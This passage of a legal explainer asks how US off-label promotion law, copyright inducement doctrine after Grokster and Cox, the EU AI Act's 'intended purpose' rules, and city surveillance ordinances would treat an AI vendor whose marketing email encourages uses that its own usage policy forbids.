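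The Pentagon, whose contractors had built Claude into their own products, gave itself 180 days to move off Anthropic's models. Amodei promised to keep supplying them "at nominal cost", with support from Anthropic's engineers, for as long as the move required. In September the department expected to finish moving its classified AI work by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

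In April, however, news reports cited by the California court indicated that NASA and the NSA, which is itself part of the Pentagon, had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model.

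## Laws that judge a product by what the seller says about it

Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over the written terms of a contract. Under some laws, a court or regulator can also consider what a vendor told its customers, so the vendor may be held responsible for a use its staff encouraged even if its policy forbids that use.

To compare these laws, imagine a company that sells a general-purpose AI assistant. Its usage policy forbids medical diagnosis, copyright infringement, ranking job applicants and identifying suspects for the police. Yet its welcome email, which goes to every new customer, makes four suggestions:

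- Upload a patient's scan and ask what is wrong.
- Upload a textbook that one colleague has bought, and make a copy for everyone on the team.
- Let the assistant rank your job applicants.
- If you work for the police, take a free month and search your video for suspects. There's no need to ask the purchasing office.

### Off-label promotion of drugs and devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves or clears most drugs and medical devices for particular uses. Doctors may also use them in other ways, known as *off-label* uses, but the manufacturer generally may not promote those uses.

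How the law treats a product depends on its *intended use*. The federal rule for medical devices, eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), defines this as the "objective intent" of the company or its representatives. Evidence of that intent can include labels, advertising, the product's design and "oral or written statements". The rule for drugs is almost identical, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Finalizes Intended Use Regulations*.

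A company can therefore commit an offence even if every word on its label is true:

1. A sales representative tells doctors that the product works for an unapproved use. This is evidence that the company intends that use.
2. The label must give adequate directions for every intended use, including any that the company has suggested only in oral advertising, under a rule reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Medical devices; adequate directions for use*. Prescription products follow a separate rule with much the same effect.
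3. The label covers only the approved use, so the product is now "misbranded".
4. Shipping a misbranded product across state lines is a crime.

The drug maker GlaxoSmithKline pleaded guilty to this offence in 2012. It had promoted Wellbutrin for weight loss, sexual problems, addiction and attention disorders when the FDA had approved it only for major depression. It did this through sales representatives and through medical education courses that were supposed to be independent. The company paid $3 billion in a settlement that also covered other drugs, unreported safety data and alleged false price reports.

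Companies object that the First Amendment protects truthful speech about a lawful activity. If a doctor may prescribe Wellbutrin for weight loss, they argue, a salesman should be free to discuss that use accurately. The government replies that a company could then get a drug approved for one use where approval is easy, advertise it for ten others and never run trials to show that it works for those uses.

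In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court confirmed that the First Amendment protects drug marketing. The next year, in *United States v. Caronia*, a federal appeals court in New York overturned the conviction of a salesman who had promoted a narcolepsy drug for other conditions. Two of the three judges concluded that prosecutors had punished him for the speech itself, but they left open whether prosecutors could use such speech as evidence of a drug's intended use. In 2015, a New York judge relied on *Caronia* to let the drug company Amarin make truthful statements about an unapproved use of its fish-oil drug.

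In *United States v. Facteau* (2023), an appeals court in Boston upheld the misdemeanour convictions of two former executives of Acclarent, a medical device company. The FDA had cleared the company's device for keeping sinuses open with saline, but the company had sold it for delivering a steroid. The court ruled that prosecutors could use the executives' statements to prove intent. In practice, using a salesman's words as evidence differs little from punishing him for them, because they may be most of the evidence against him.

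The suggestion about the scan would expose the AI company to this law. Software that diagnoses illness from scans is generally a medical device, and the company has no clearance to sell one. The FDA could treat the email as evidence of intended use despite the policy. The agency would probably start with a warning letter, and a sensible company would delete the suggestion.

If the company had said nothing and known that some doctors uploaded scans, the case against it would be weaker. Under the eCFR text, knowledge of off-label use is not enough by itself to show intent. But that protection covers only devices the FDA has already cleared, approved or exempted, so the maker of an ordinary AI assistant couldn't count on it.

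### Grokster's marketing and Cox's silence

The US Copyright Act doesn't specify when a seller is responsible for its customers' infringement, so judges have decided this case by case. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled that Sony wasn't liable for selling video recorders, because the recorders had substantial lawful uses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026).

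*MGM v. Grokster* (2005) concerned free file-sharing software, which people could use lawfully but mostly used to swap copyrighted music and films. The Court ruled unanimously that a distributor is liable if it aims to promote infringement, "as shown by clear expression or other affirmative steps". Grokster and another defendant, StreamCast, had tried to attract former users of Napster, a similar service that had lost in court. They had also guided users who emailed for help playing copyrighted films. The Court noted that ordinary technical support wouldn't create liability by itself, but in this case the support was part of a pattern of promoting infringement.

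StreamCast may never have released some of the advertisements in the record. The Court still counted them as evidence of what the company wanted its software to do. It sent the case back to the lower court, and Grokster soon settled for $50 million and shut down.

LimeWire, another file-sharing company, asked people downloading its software to confirm that they wouldn't use it for copyright infringement. In 2010 a federal judge in New York found that this was not a meaningful effort to prevent infringement, and held the company liable for inducing it.

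The Supreme Court narrowed the law in March 2026 in *Cox v. Sony*. Cox, an internet provider, had received more than 160,000 notices alleging infringement by its subscribers. It prohibited infringement and had warned and suspended some customers, according to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Music companies argued that Cox should have cut off repeat offenders, and a jury awarded them $1 billion.

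The Court threw out the verdict. It held that a company is liable for contributing to infringement only if it encouraged the infringement or sold a service tailored to it. Knowing that some customers will infringe is not enough. *Grokster* remains good law, but it now covers one of only two grounds for liability. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result but objected to limiting liability to these two grounds. She warned that internet providers would have little reason left to act against infringing customers. The Congressional Research Service notes that the ruling also makes it harder to sue AI companies over what their users do.

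A separate doctrine holds companies liable when they profit directly from infringement they could have stopped. The appeals court found Cox not liable under it because Cox charged a flat monthly fee. An AI company that charges for each unit of text might have more trouble, since it would earn more for every copied page.

The suggestion about the textbook looks like encouragement. If customers followed it, the publisher could sue the AI company and use the email as evidence. The company could argue that one careless employee's message doesn't represent its aims, but that would be hard to argue about a template sent to everyone. The publisher could seek up to $30,000 for each book, or $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Without the email, a claim based only on the company's knowledge of the infringement would probably fail under *Cox*, even if the publisher had complained for years.

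Both bodies of US law treat a seller who encourages a use much more harshly than one who only knows about it. This gives vendors a good reason to check what their sales staff write, but a weaker one to find out what customers are doing.

### Intended purpose in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its *intended purpose*. Article 3(12) defines this as the use the provider (the vendor) intends, as specified in its instructions, technical documentation and "promotional or sales materials and statements". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the full wording. The high-risk uses listed in the Act include ranking job applicants and several uses in policing.

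According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), if a vendor's examples or product positioning promote a high-risk use, the system counts as high-risk and these duties apply, even if the terms of service ban that use. Vendors are supposed to describe any limits "clearly, concretely, and coherently" in all their materials. The guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026).

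Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to supply instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and human oversight. Article 26 requires customers who deploy these systems to follow the instructions, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority".

Article 26 also has stricter rules for police who use face recognition on recorded footage. They may not rely solely on the software's output to make a decision that harms someone legally, and they must document each use in the police file. Many American departments have a similar rule against relying solely on a match, but only as internal policy.

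Most of this doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties, mainly because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready.

| Provision | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Article 3(12), definition of intended purpose | Has applied since 2 February 2025 |
| Article 4, staff AI literacy | Has applied since 2 February 2025, but weakened in July 2026 |
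| Articles 13 and 26, for listed uses such as recruitment and policing | Postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 13 and 26, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Postponed from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 |

Systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030, so a police force using an older system may have more than three years to prepare.

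Article 4 of the EU AI Act originally required providers and deployers of AI to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Those companies now only have to "take measures to support the development" of that literacy, and don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a given level. EU lawmakers justified the change by citing the burden on companies, especially smaller ones. An employer could probably now comply by providing a reasonable course, even if it doesn't work. Article 4 covers a company's own staff and others who operate AI on its behalf, so it doesn't require vendors to train their customers.

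If the AI company emailed its suggestion about job applicants to European customers today, it wouldn't yet breach Articles 13 or 26. From December 2027, regulators could treat the assistant as a high-risk system because of that email, whatever the policy said. The company would then have to meet all the requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management and technical documentation, or face a fine.

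The email could also shift responsibility from the customer to the vendor. DLA Piper (2026) notes that a customer who puts a general-purpose tool to a high-risk use may take on the provider's duties. That would be fair if all the vendor's documents had ruled out recruitment. But a customer who had followed the welcome email could reply that the vendor had intended this use. The customer could even argue that the email was part of the instructions for use, which the Act defines broadly as information from the provider about the system's purpose and proper use. No court has tested that argument.

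Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned the sale of AI systems intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. An app's advertisements could establish that purpose even if its terms forbade such images. The ban also covers systems not intended for this if users can foreseeably and reliably produce such images and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. A vendor that keeps quiet about a known misuse therefore has less protection under this ban than under *Cox*.

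### Council approval before police get the tool

None of these laws deals well with the email's fourth suggestion. An American officer who searches video for a suspect isn't treating a patient and usually isn't infringing copyright, and the AI Act doesn't govern American police. Some US cities and counties instead regulate how police acquire surveillance technology. The ACLU has promoted a model law since 2016, and cities including Seattle, Oakland and San Francisco have such ordinances.

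Under Oakland's 2018 ordinance, a city department needs the council's approval before it acquires surveillance technology, even if no money changes hands, so the rule covers free trials. The department also needs approval to use an existing tool in a new way, so approval for one purpose doesn't let it gradually add others.

Before the council votes, the department must publish a report on the technology's likely effects and a proposed policy on its use. The policy must cover permitted uses, data sharing, audits and training. Council members can therefore ask who will teach the officers and what the course contains. Many of the departments that bought Tasers let the manufacturer decide both.

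If Oakland's police accepted the free month without approval, the city would be breaking its own ordinance, and residents could sue to stop it. The AI company would probably face no penalty, because the ordinance binds the city and not its suppliers. This is a weakness when the company itself tells officers to skip the purchasing office.

An ordinance that applies to departments may also not cover an officer who signs up on their own, like the Seattle detective with the Clearview account. A city could extend the rule to any employee who uses surveillance technology for work, but it would still have to find out about the account.

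Voters can also loosen these laws. In March 2024, San Francisco approved a ballot measure that lets police use new surveillance technology for up to a year before submitting a policy for approval. That is long enough to complete a free trial like Taser's.
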